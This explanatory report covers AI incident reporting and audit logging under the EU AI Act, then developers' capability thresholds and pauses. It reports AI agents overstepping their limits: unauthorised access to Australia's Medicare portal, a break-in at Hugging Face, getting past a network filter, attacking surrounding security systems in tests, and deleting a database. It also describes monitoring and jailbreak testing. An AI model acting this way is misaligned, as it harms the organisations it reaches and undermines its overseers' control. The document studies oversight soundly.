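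2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025) lists deaths, serious harm to someone's health and significant disruption of critical infrastructure among serious incidents. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the provider to report such an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused it or probably did, and no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that is still investigating may send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

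The provider must also investigate and correct the fault, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. An engineer who replaces a faulty model could destroy evidence of the cause. It is safer to stop the system, save a copy, notify the authorities and then repair it.

The start date of the reporting duty is less clear. The same page gives 2 August 2026, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* describes a grace period for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. A provider with a system already in use should ask a lawyer which date applies.

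### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The agent retrieved non-public files, but OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The Australian government learned of the breach almost three months later.

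Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government later presented to parliament. The table uses Australian time, which puts the access early on 19 June.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
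| From the email to its first reading | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| From the first reading to taking the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| From the email to informing the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI found the incident during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which may explain part of the first delay but not the at least four more weeks that passed before it told the government. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, uses for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox daily, and nobody noticed the message on the day it arrived. OpenAI's team in Australia could have telephoned the agency and asked for confirmation.

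Services Australia was also slow. It left the portal online until it had confirmed the weakness, and it rated the incident as low impact. That rating was reasonable for a portal of mostly aggregate statistics, but it seems to have delayed notice to people who needed to know for other reasons. Australia's AI Safety Institute, for example, heard about the incident only after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told the institute.

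Deadlines like those in the AI Act would have addressed only part of this delay. They run from the day a company becomes aware of an incident, so a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI's email. The limit would not have covered the weeks before OpenAI discovered the access. A company can shorten that period only by checking its agents' actions soon after they happen.

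Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, and criticised OpenAI for the late notice. His government set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI-related security incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation will also examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the access.

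The public learned of the breach last. On 18 September, Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about it without the other's consent. A short silence can be justified while engineers fix a weakness that others might exploit, but the portal had been offline since 15 September. The extra days of silence probably did little harm because there was no sign that patient data had leaked. If an insurer's agent had exposed claimants' bank details, the claimants would have needed to know at once to watch their accounts.

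## Keeping and using audit logs

OpenAI discovered its agent's access to the Medicare portal by reviewing records of past runs. An audit log is an automatic, protected record of what a system and its overseers did, which other people can use to reconstruct events. The insurer needs one to investigate individual mistakes and to check whether its intervention points work.

### What a log entry contains

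Suppose a claimant complains in June that the insurer wrongly refused her claim in March. The investigator needs to know what input the system received, what it did, which version was running, and which triggers fired or failed to fire. If a handler reviewed the claim, the investigator also needs to know who the handler was, what they saw, what they decided and how long they took. The table shows a complete entry for this claim.

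| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry and claim | Entry 51,207; claim 88-1043, a water-damaged kitchen ceiling |
| Versions | Claims model 4.2, January policy wording, trigger settings 17 |
| Input | Claim form, plumber's invoice for €640, three photographs |
| Proposed decision | Refuse, because the policy excludes slow leaks |
| Estimated chance of error | 5% |
| Triggers that fired | Chance of error above 3.6% |
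| Triggers that did not fire | Storm (11 roof claims in the district, limit 50), new policy wording, unfamiliar claim, home without heating or water |
| Escalation | Sent to handler 27 on 3 March at 10:02; she opened it at 10:31 |
| What the handler saw | The proposed refusal, the claim form, the invoice and two photographs; the third did not load |
| Human decision | Confirm the refusal, at 10:37 |
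| Reason given | The photographs show old stains |
| Result | Refusal letter sent at 10:40 |

In June the claimant points to her third photograph, which shows a split pipe. The log entry shows how the handler missed it. If the log recorded only that handler 27 confirmed the refusal after six minutes, the insurer would probably blame the handler and leave the fault in its review screen unfixed. Even the fuller entry doesn't show whether the handler read the invoice, only that the screen displayed it.

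The entry includes the triggers that did not fire, because a missed intervention may leave no other trace. It also records the version of the trigger settings, because the insurer may have changed the threshold since March and the investigator needs to know which threshold applied.

*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI systems against the EU's AI Act, lists five kinds of logging gap that work well as a checklist. The log may leave out whole types of event, lack necessary fields, or have no link to the system version that was running. The organisation may delete the log too early, or record events by hand or only for a sample of cases. For example, an insurer that logged only every tenth claim would have no record of the claim for nine in ten claimants who complained.

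For AI agents, the entry also has to link an approval to the exact action approved. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a standard from OWASP, a software security foundation, under which logs of security-critical actions should record the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. If a handler approves a €700 payment and the agent then pays €900, an entry that reads only "payment approved" would not show the difference.

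### What the AI Act requires

A guide by Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), reproduces Article 12, the Act's rule on automatic recording. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation.

Article 12 lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. The article does not expressly require logs to show what a reviewer saw or how long the review took.

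Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, and this would probably apply to an insurer with a high-risk system.

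The condition about control matters when an organisation rents its AI system. The provider's servers may hold the model's inputs and outputs while the insurer's servers hold the handler's decision, so neither company has the whole log entry. The contract should let an investigator combine the two parts, which is easy if both companies record the same claim number and synchronise their clocks.

Six months can also be too short. The insurer could delete the March entry in September, but the claimant might not find the mould behind her kitchen wall until November. The insurer should base the retention period on how long a mistake can stay hidden and how long people have to challenge it.

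According to *Agentic process evidence*, Articles 19 and 26 start on the same dates as Article 12, the earliest in December 2027. There may be exceptions for safety components of certain products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements, including Articles 12, 14 and 19, where product law gives at least equal protection. It must specify the limits by 2 August 2027. The Commission cannot limit Article 26 this way.

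### The two draft standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, are preparing ISO/IEC 24970 on logging in AI systems. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, is preparing prEN 18229-1, which builds on ISO/IEC 24970 and relates it to the Act.

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the events that call for a log entry under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operation includes software errors and unusual inputs, while automated monitoring includes signs of bias and gradual changes in the model's behaviour. The draft calls all these events triggers, although most would not send anything to a person. In its summary of the draft, the engineering association VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists what an entry about an error should record, such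 as the error's severity, retries, and any fallback, escalation and recovery.

According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running. The insurer, for example, might learn only from complaints that its review screen sometimes fails to load photographs, and then add a log field to record those failures.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* counts an expected change that does not happen as an event. This is useful for planned intervention, where the important event is often that nobody answered a message or that a trigger did not fire during a storm. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to arrange for logs to be kept until people can identify and attribute the harm, which may take much longer than six months.

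For Article 12, CEN's draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is narrower than an investigator might want. The March refusal could pass that check, since the system ran the right version on an ordinary claim.

Neither standard was final in mid-2026. Adam Leon Smith reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment (*Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). In July, Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, still listed both as under development (*AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). CEN's catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date for prEN 18229-1. CEN and its electrical engineering counterpart, CENELEC, had aimed to have the Act's key standards available by the end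 of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

After the European standard is published, the European Commission must review it and cite it in the EU's Official Journal before it has legal effect, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The first AI Act standard to get this far covers quality management rather than logging, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). If CEN keeps to its date, the Commission will have about six months for its review before the first logging duties apply, so a provider should design its log now and leave room for extra fields.

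### What event logs leave out

Suppose a handler approves a wrong refusal because she believes the system has already compared the photographs with the invoice, when the insurer expects her to do it. A log of system events would show an input, an output, a referral and an approval, but no error.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It says many serious failures come from breakdowns between the two, such as confusion about who is responsible for what, rather than from a single bad output. It proposes recording six further things. The examples from the insurer are invented.

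| What to record | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Transfers of authority | The agent hands the claim to handler 27 at 10:02 and gets it back at 10:37 |
| Declared and observed role of the system | The insurer calls the system an adviser, but handlers confirm 998 of its 1,000 refusals |
| Oversight checkpoints | The handler could have stopped the letter before 10:40 and did not |
| Repair of misunderstandings | The claimant writes that the stains are from an earlier leak, and someone corrects the file |
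| Signs of shared understanding | The handler confirms that comparing the photographs with the invoice is her job |
| Owner of the final decision | Handler 27, not the system |

One of the paper's cases is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. An event log would show a question and a quick answer. The failure becomes visible only when the record also includes the passenger's refund request, the airline's refusal and an employee's later admission that the chatbot's words were misleading. Those steps happened outside the chatbot, possibly in software that doesn't share a case number with it.

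The legal part of the argument is open to doubt because it rests on an interpretation of Article 12, whose text does not mention transfers of authority or misunderstandings. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) relies on Article 14 instead. It argues that a log may meet the recording duty and still be useless as evidence of oversight if it does not show which action a person approved. It also accepts that even a well-structured record does not prove oversight was effective.

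*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed a tool to record every call to its language models. The records helped its engineers diagnose errors, but they identified only the customer organisation behind each call, so nobody could determine which person had overseen a result. The IETF internet draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) proposes that auditors be able to link approvals and confirmations to the tool calls that followed. The draft is a working proposal, not an adopted standard.

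The six additions still need testing. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* illustrates them with an invented hiring process and the Air Canada case, but neither can show that the additions would help investigators find the causes of failures more often. Some of the fields are hard to fill in automatically. Software can record a transfer of control but can't easily detect that a handler has misunderstood her role. The insurer could begin by recording transfers, checkpoints and the owner of the decision, then ask handlers about misunderstandings when it investigates a mistake.

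### Showing that nobody changed the log

An employee who made a costly mistake, or the company accountable for it, may be able to edit the log. *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, published by Help Net Security, points out that the Act does not say logs must be tamper-proof. An investigator can compare an ordinary log with bank statements and emails, so the log has some value as evidence even if someone could have altered it unnoticed. The article, whose author is building a tool for signing logs, goes too far in treating such a log as worthless. Still, outsiders have good reason to want more than the organisation's word that nobody has changed the log.

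A common method uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from data. Any change to the data almost certainly produces a different code. If the program calculates each entry's code from both the entry and the previous entry's code, the entries form a chain.

A simplified log computes each code by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the payment in euros, and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from 111, so a first payment of €640 gives 7 × 111 + 640 = 1,417, and the first code is 417. Suppose someone changes the second payment from €700 to €200 to hide that the agent exceeded its €500 limit without approval.

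| Entry | Payment | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €640 | 417 | 417 |
| 2 | €700, changed to €200 | 619 | 119 |
| 3 | €90 | 423 | 923 |

If he changes only the payment, the old code 619 no longer matches it. If he also replaces that code with 119, the third entry stops matching, because its code came from 619, so he has to recalculate every later code too. Someone with full control of the log can do this, so the insurer should regularly send the latest code to an outsider, such as its auditor. The altered log now ends in 923, which doesn't match the 423 the auditor has on file.

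Someone could easily change the data without changing the code in this toy calculation. A payment of €1,700 would give the same code as €700, because only the last three digits count. Real hash functions produce far longer codes, and nobody has a practical way to find different data with the same code.

A chain protects only the entries covered by the auditor's copy. If the insurer sends a code once an hour, someone can rewrite up to an hour of entries before the next code is sent. They can also delete the newest entries without breaking the chain, so each entry needs a running number. In an internet draft, Sato uses such numbers to detect gaps, but warns that harmless gaps can raise so many false alarms that people stop paying attention. Sato also addresses stolen signing keys, which a thief can use to sign false entries that look genuine.

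Hashing cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. If the agent pays a bill through a route that bypasses the log, every hash will still match. The insurer can find such payments by comparing the log with a record that somebody else keeps. If the bank lists 4,312 payments for the day and the log lists 4,309, the insurer needs to account for the other three.

A valid chain also does not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. *Traccia* (2026) describes a platform as hashing each input and output, linking decisions to the people who approved them, and guaranteeing that the stored evidence faithfully represents the original interaction. Hashes can show that nobody altered the evidence later, but not that handler 27 was the person at the keyboard or that she examined the file before she clicked.

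### How much to record

A complete log conflicts with privacy because it contains photographs of people's homes and a minute-by-minute account of how handlers work. *Engaged AI Governance* notes that identifying individual overseers may raise data protection concerns. The insurer can record a number instead of the handler's name and keep the list of names and numbers separately, where only investigators can see it. It should also decide in advance whether managers may use the log to judge how fast someone works. If they may, handlers have a reason to leave files open longer, which would make the recorded review times useless.

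If the insurer has to erase a claimant's data, removing her entry from a chained log would break every later link. The insurer can avoid this by storing personal data outside the chain and putting only a hash of the data in the entry. A hash of something easy to guess, such as a name and the word "refused", could still identify her, because anyone can hash likely names and compare the results. The software should add a long random number to the data before hashing it. The insurer later deletes the number along with the data, and the chain stays intact.

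Storage is affordable if the log doesn't duplicate large files. At 5 kilobytes of text per entry, 10,000 entries a day come to about 9 gigabytes in six months. Copying 10 megabytes of photographs into each entry would raise this to about 18 terabytes. The log can instead contain a hash and a reference to the claim file, provided the insurer keeps that file for as long as it keeps the entry. Logging can also slow a system down, according to ISO/IEC's draft. The delay matters more for a system in a car than for one that handles insurance claims.

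Even a complete log has limited value if nobody reads it in time, as in the Medicare case, and reading is the main bottleneck. At two minutes per entry, people would need about 333 hours to read one day's log, more than three times what the insurer's 13 reviewers work in a day. The insurer should therefore record every claim but have people read only a sample, along with the entries that software flags because something looks wrong. Each entry also needs a version that a claims handler can understand without an engineer.

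Automated vehicles log more selectively. The UN rules approved in June 2026 require them to record safety-related events. An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, provides an example of such a recorder. It requires the recorder to store a fixed list of events, including each time the system switches on or off, each request for the driver to take over, each driver override, and the start of each emergency manoeuvre. The recorder also stores the time of each event and identifies the software version. A separate crash recorder stores details such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a collision.

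The lane-keeping recorder is designed mainly to establish whether the person or the system was driving. Its short list is easy to read and contains little personal data, but it is less useful for judging whether a handover could have worked. In the motorway example, the driver who was reading had 1.5 seconds to spare. Two times recorded to the nearest second can misstate the interval between them by up to a second, which is most of that margin. The recorder also can't show whether she had noticed the closed lane.

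The insurer can combine the two approaches by keeping a short, fixed record for every claim. When a claim reaches a handler, it can add what she saw and why she made her decision. It still needs the trigger values for claims that nobody reviewed, because it will search those claims for cases where someone should have intervened.

### Finding the interventions that never happened

On a normal day, the insurer's systems refer 800 of 10,000 claims to people and decide the other 9,200 automatically. Reviewers correct errors only in the claims referred to them. To learn about errors in the rest, the insurer can draw a random sample of those claims from the log and have experienced handlers decide each one again.

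Suppose the handlers check 300 claims thoroughly and find no errors. As before, this puts the true error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 1% would produce such a result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). But 1% of 9,200 claims is still 92 errors a day. To show with the same confidence that there are fewer than about 9 a day, the handlers would have to check about 3,000 claims without finding an error, which would take 300 hours.

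If they find three errors in the 300 claims, the true rate is probably between 0.2% and 2.9%, or about 20 to 270 errors a day. That range is wide, but the log also shows what the three claims have in common. Suppose all three included a handwritten repair estimate, which the system may have misread. They could share this by chance, so the insurer searches the log for other claims with handwritten estimates and checks 100 of them. If 9 are wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate among such claims is about 5% to 16%, which is above the 3.6% at which review becomes worthwhile.

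A random sample is inefficient for finding rare problems, so the insurer should also look at claims that narrowly missed a trigger, such as those from a district with 48 roof claims when the limit is 50. For each upheld complaint or reopened file, the investigator can check which trigger should have fired and what value the software recorded for it.

The log can't supply information that the system never had. The entry for the storm victim who reported a stained ceiling as a burst pipe will show that no trigger fired, which was correct given what the system was told.

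### Changing the intervention list

A missed intervention can have several causes, and each calls for a different change.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger on the list covered the case | A missing intervention point | Add one |
| A relevant trigger came close to firing | A limit in the wrong place | Move it |
| The trigger fired, but nobody opened the case in time | The wrong person, too little staff or a poor default | Change the responsible person, the staffing or the default |
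| A reviewer opened the case and approved the error | Weak review | Improve the information, the screen or the workload |
| A trigger fires often, and reviewers change almost nothing | An unnecessary trigger, or reviewers who miss errors | Measure the catch rate, then decide |

The handwritten estimates need a new intervention point, and the insurer should add the document type to the log if it isn't already there. If 60 such claims arrive each day, reviewing them will take six hours a day, so the insurer has to schedule that time before the new intervention point goes live.

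To choose a new limit, the insurer can test different values on past log entries. Suppose it has checked the roof claims from every busy day in the past six months, including claims that no one reviewed at the time. The table shows what would have happened under three different limits.

| Roof claims in a district above which the trigger fires | Claims referred in six months | Wrong decisions among them |
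|---|---|---|
| 50 | 960 | 190 |
| 40 | 1,050 | 215 |
| 20 | 1,400 | 222 |

Lowering the limit from 50 to 40 adds 90 reviews, which cost €450. The claims reviewed contain 25 errors, and reviewers who catch 70% of them save the insurer €3,500. Lowering it further to 20 adds another 350 reviews, which cost €1,750, but those claims contain only 7 errors, so the expected saving is €980. The insurer should choose 40 and test it on the next storm, because a limit that fits past storms may suit the next one less.

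Removing a trigger needs the most caution, because a low number of corrections can mean that reviewers are missing errors. Suppose the check for unfamiliar claims referred 2,000 claims in a month, and reviewers corrected 14 of them. The reviews cost €10,000 and saved €2,800. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, the claims contained only about 20, and the insurer has good reason to drop the check. But if reviewers catch only 14% of planted errors, the claims contained about 100 errors, and careful reviewers who caught 70% of them could have saved €14,000. In that case, the insurer should improve the review and keep the trigger.

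Some triggers should stay even if they rarely fire or rarely lead to a correction. A year without a storm doesn't show that the storm trigger is unnecessary, and the insurer must keep any review that the law requires, whatever it costs. When the insurer removes a trigger, it should keep sampling claims that the trigger would have referred, in case the errors return.

The log should record every change to the intervention list, with the date, the reason and the person who approved it. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a wrong refusal from March can't tell whether the software failed to apply a trigger or the insurer had switched that trigger off the week before.

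## Thresholds at which AI developers promise to stop or add safeguards

An intervention list can cover a whole AI model as well as its individual decisions. The developer names a dangerous capability in advance, tests each new model for it, and states how the company will respond if a model has that capability. The intervention point is a level of capability, the trigger is a set of test results, and the response may be new safeguards or a halt to training.

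These promises are known as if-then commitments. Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy around them in September 2023, when language models were still essentially chat programs. The policy required stricter safeguards at higher levels of capability, but left the highest levels largely undefined because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic's announcement of the third version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). California, New York and the EU have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks.

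### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three capabilities.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
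| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

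OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold. A model that reaches its Critical threshold also needs them during development, because an employee could misuse it or it could cause harm by itself. OpenAI says it will halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's automated tests have preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, can order deeper tests, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. A test score doesn't automatically trigger the safeguards, because people must first judge that all the evidence together is strong enough.

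### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns automated research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers do not.

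A model would meet the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it sees the pace of AI progress double, or expects it to, probably because of AI's own contribution and in a way that points to further acceleration. Doubling means that two years' progress happens in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 9 times, so in a year at double speed it grows 9 × 9 = 81 times.

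Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development should continue. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

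In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its Critical cyber threshold to GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. The table combines the dates in three of OpenAI's 2026 announcements: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra*.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded from internal tests that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level |
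| 7 August | Published this conclusion and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra was Critical, judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and restricted access to its cyber capabilities |

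Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Its training data might have included the answers, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

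The definition of Critical refers to "many" such systems, but the published examples are a browser and an operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. Even if it didn't, declaring the level too early was safer than declaring it too late, because waiting for attacks on many systems would have meant developing the model with weaker protection.

The evidence for the safeguards is harder to judge. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a test that used tricks to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation illustrates why refusals alone would not be enough. OpenAI also uses software that detects misuse and watches risky accounts.

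OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it ran, but if it ran 50, Astra's true rate could still be almost 6%.

At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards may also block legitimate work. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the flagged action, so the protection depends partly on the kind of approval request that people often grant without checking.

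Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. It did not halt all of Astra's development in August, and smaller-scale training continued. This may have complied with the framework, because OpenAI had not yet determined that Astra was Critical. The rule also allows development to resume once the company has specified the safeguards, even if it has not finished building them. In a single announcement on 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were adequate, so the rule never clearly required it to stop.

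OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### When tests are inconclusive

A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability must decide how much doubt justifies a pause, which work to stop, and what evidence would show whether the model has the capability. OpenAI's framework requires the company to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but does not require it to stop training.

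The rule for stopping a faulty payment system also applies here, although the numbers are much less certain. Suppose a pause costs $50 million. Without new safeguards, a Critical model would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $200 billion of damage during that time. The pause is worthwhile when

chance that the model is Critical × 0.001 × $200 billion > $50 million, or chance > 25%.

If the chance of damage is 1 in 100, the threshold falls to 2.5%. Nobody can measure that chance well, so the threshold depends mostly on a guess. The developer bears the losses from a pause, while other people would suffer most of the damage, so a developer that considers only its own losses will wait too long to pause.

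More testing may not show in time whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that it is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. When the risk has remained uncertain, the company has added the safeguards as a precaution.

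Anthropic's automated research threshold led to a similar problem in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so the actual speedup could be well below or well above it.

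People who saw much of the same evidence reached different conclusions. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the automated research threshold, based on the progress it expected. In a separate document, Anthropic said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration, so a developer can reach a threshold without being able to name the model that crossed it.

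### Pauses that followed incidents and other tests

Several interventions in 2026 had causes other than a capability threshold.

| Intervention | What prompted it | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during a test, along with the early Astra results | Two weeks of training on models meant for release, and the largest planned run for longer |
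| OpenAI, September | An agent that got past a network filter during training | Other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models |
| OpenAI, September | Internal tests in which GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The public release planned for October |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | The first stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks |

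The Press Trust of India reported the cause given here for OpenAI's September pause, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites. Reuters reported the shelved release, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* describes Anthropic's delay.

The thresholds in OpenAI's framework concern what a model can do, but OpenAI intervened at least partly because of what its models did. In tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated High, often attacked the wrong target, while Astra, which had the higher rating of Critical, never did. A developer therefore needs triggers for behaviour as well as capability.

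OpenAI introduced a threshold for pausing model activity in August. Software monitors its models during training and testing, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models.

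This rule would fit well on an intervention list. But the two steps can take an hour, and the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. OpenAI therefore also needs automatic blocks for actions that do harm quickly. It says Astra's monitoring in public use can automatically stop suspected unauthorised activity.

The conditions for restarting are less precise, and the company that wants to resume judges whether they have been met. OpenAI resumed its largest run once its new requirements were in place, and Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

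### Reasons to fix thresholds early

It is easier for a company to agree to a strict rule before any model meets it, because once a model is finished, customers are waiting and competitors are close behind. In 2025, a critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical cyber threshold sounded extremely high. Less than 17 months after publishing the framework, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached that threshold.

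An early threshold also gives engineers a reason to prepare. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better software for blocking dangerous biological and chemical content, and the software was ready when the company activated stricter safeguards in May 2025.

Published thresholds let outsiders disagree with a company about something specific. For example, before Anthropic announced its own decision, Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' findings with Anthropic's definition of the threshold and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed it.

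Outside scrutiny still depends on what the company lets people see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. The second reason is serious, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

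### Reasons for doubt

One objection to these promises is that measurement is poor, as the biology tests and METR's wide interval show. Another is that a pause by one company may achieve little if others continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports slowing AI development but calls stopping it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

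OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

Companies can also rewrite their rules. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in 2025. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Anthropic revised its automated research threshold in April and July 2026. The July version excludes cases where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so overall progress stays steady. That clarification is reasonable, and Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months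 later. But a company could also move a threshold just before a model reached it.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's policy change on 24 February 2026 is the best test of these arguments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The third version of the policy removed this unconditional commitment.

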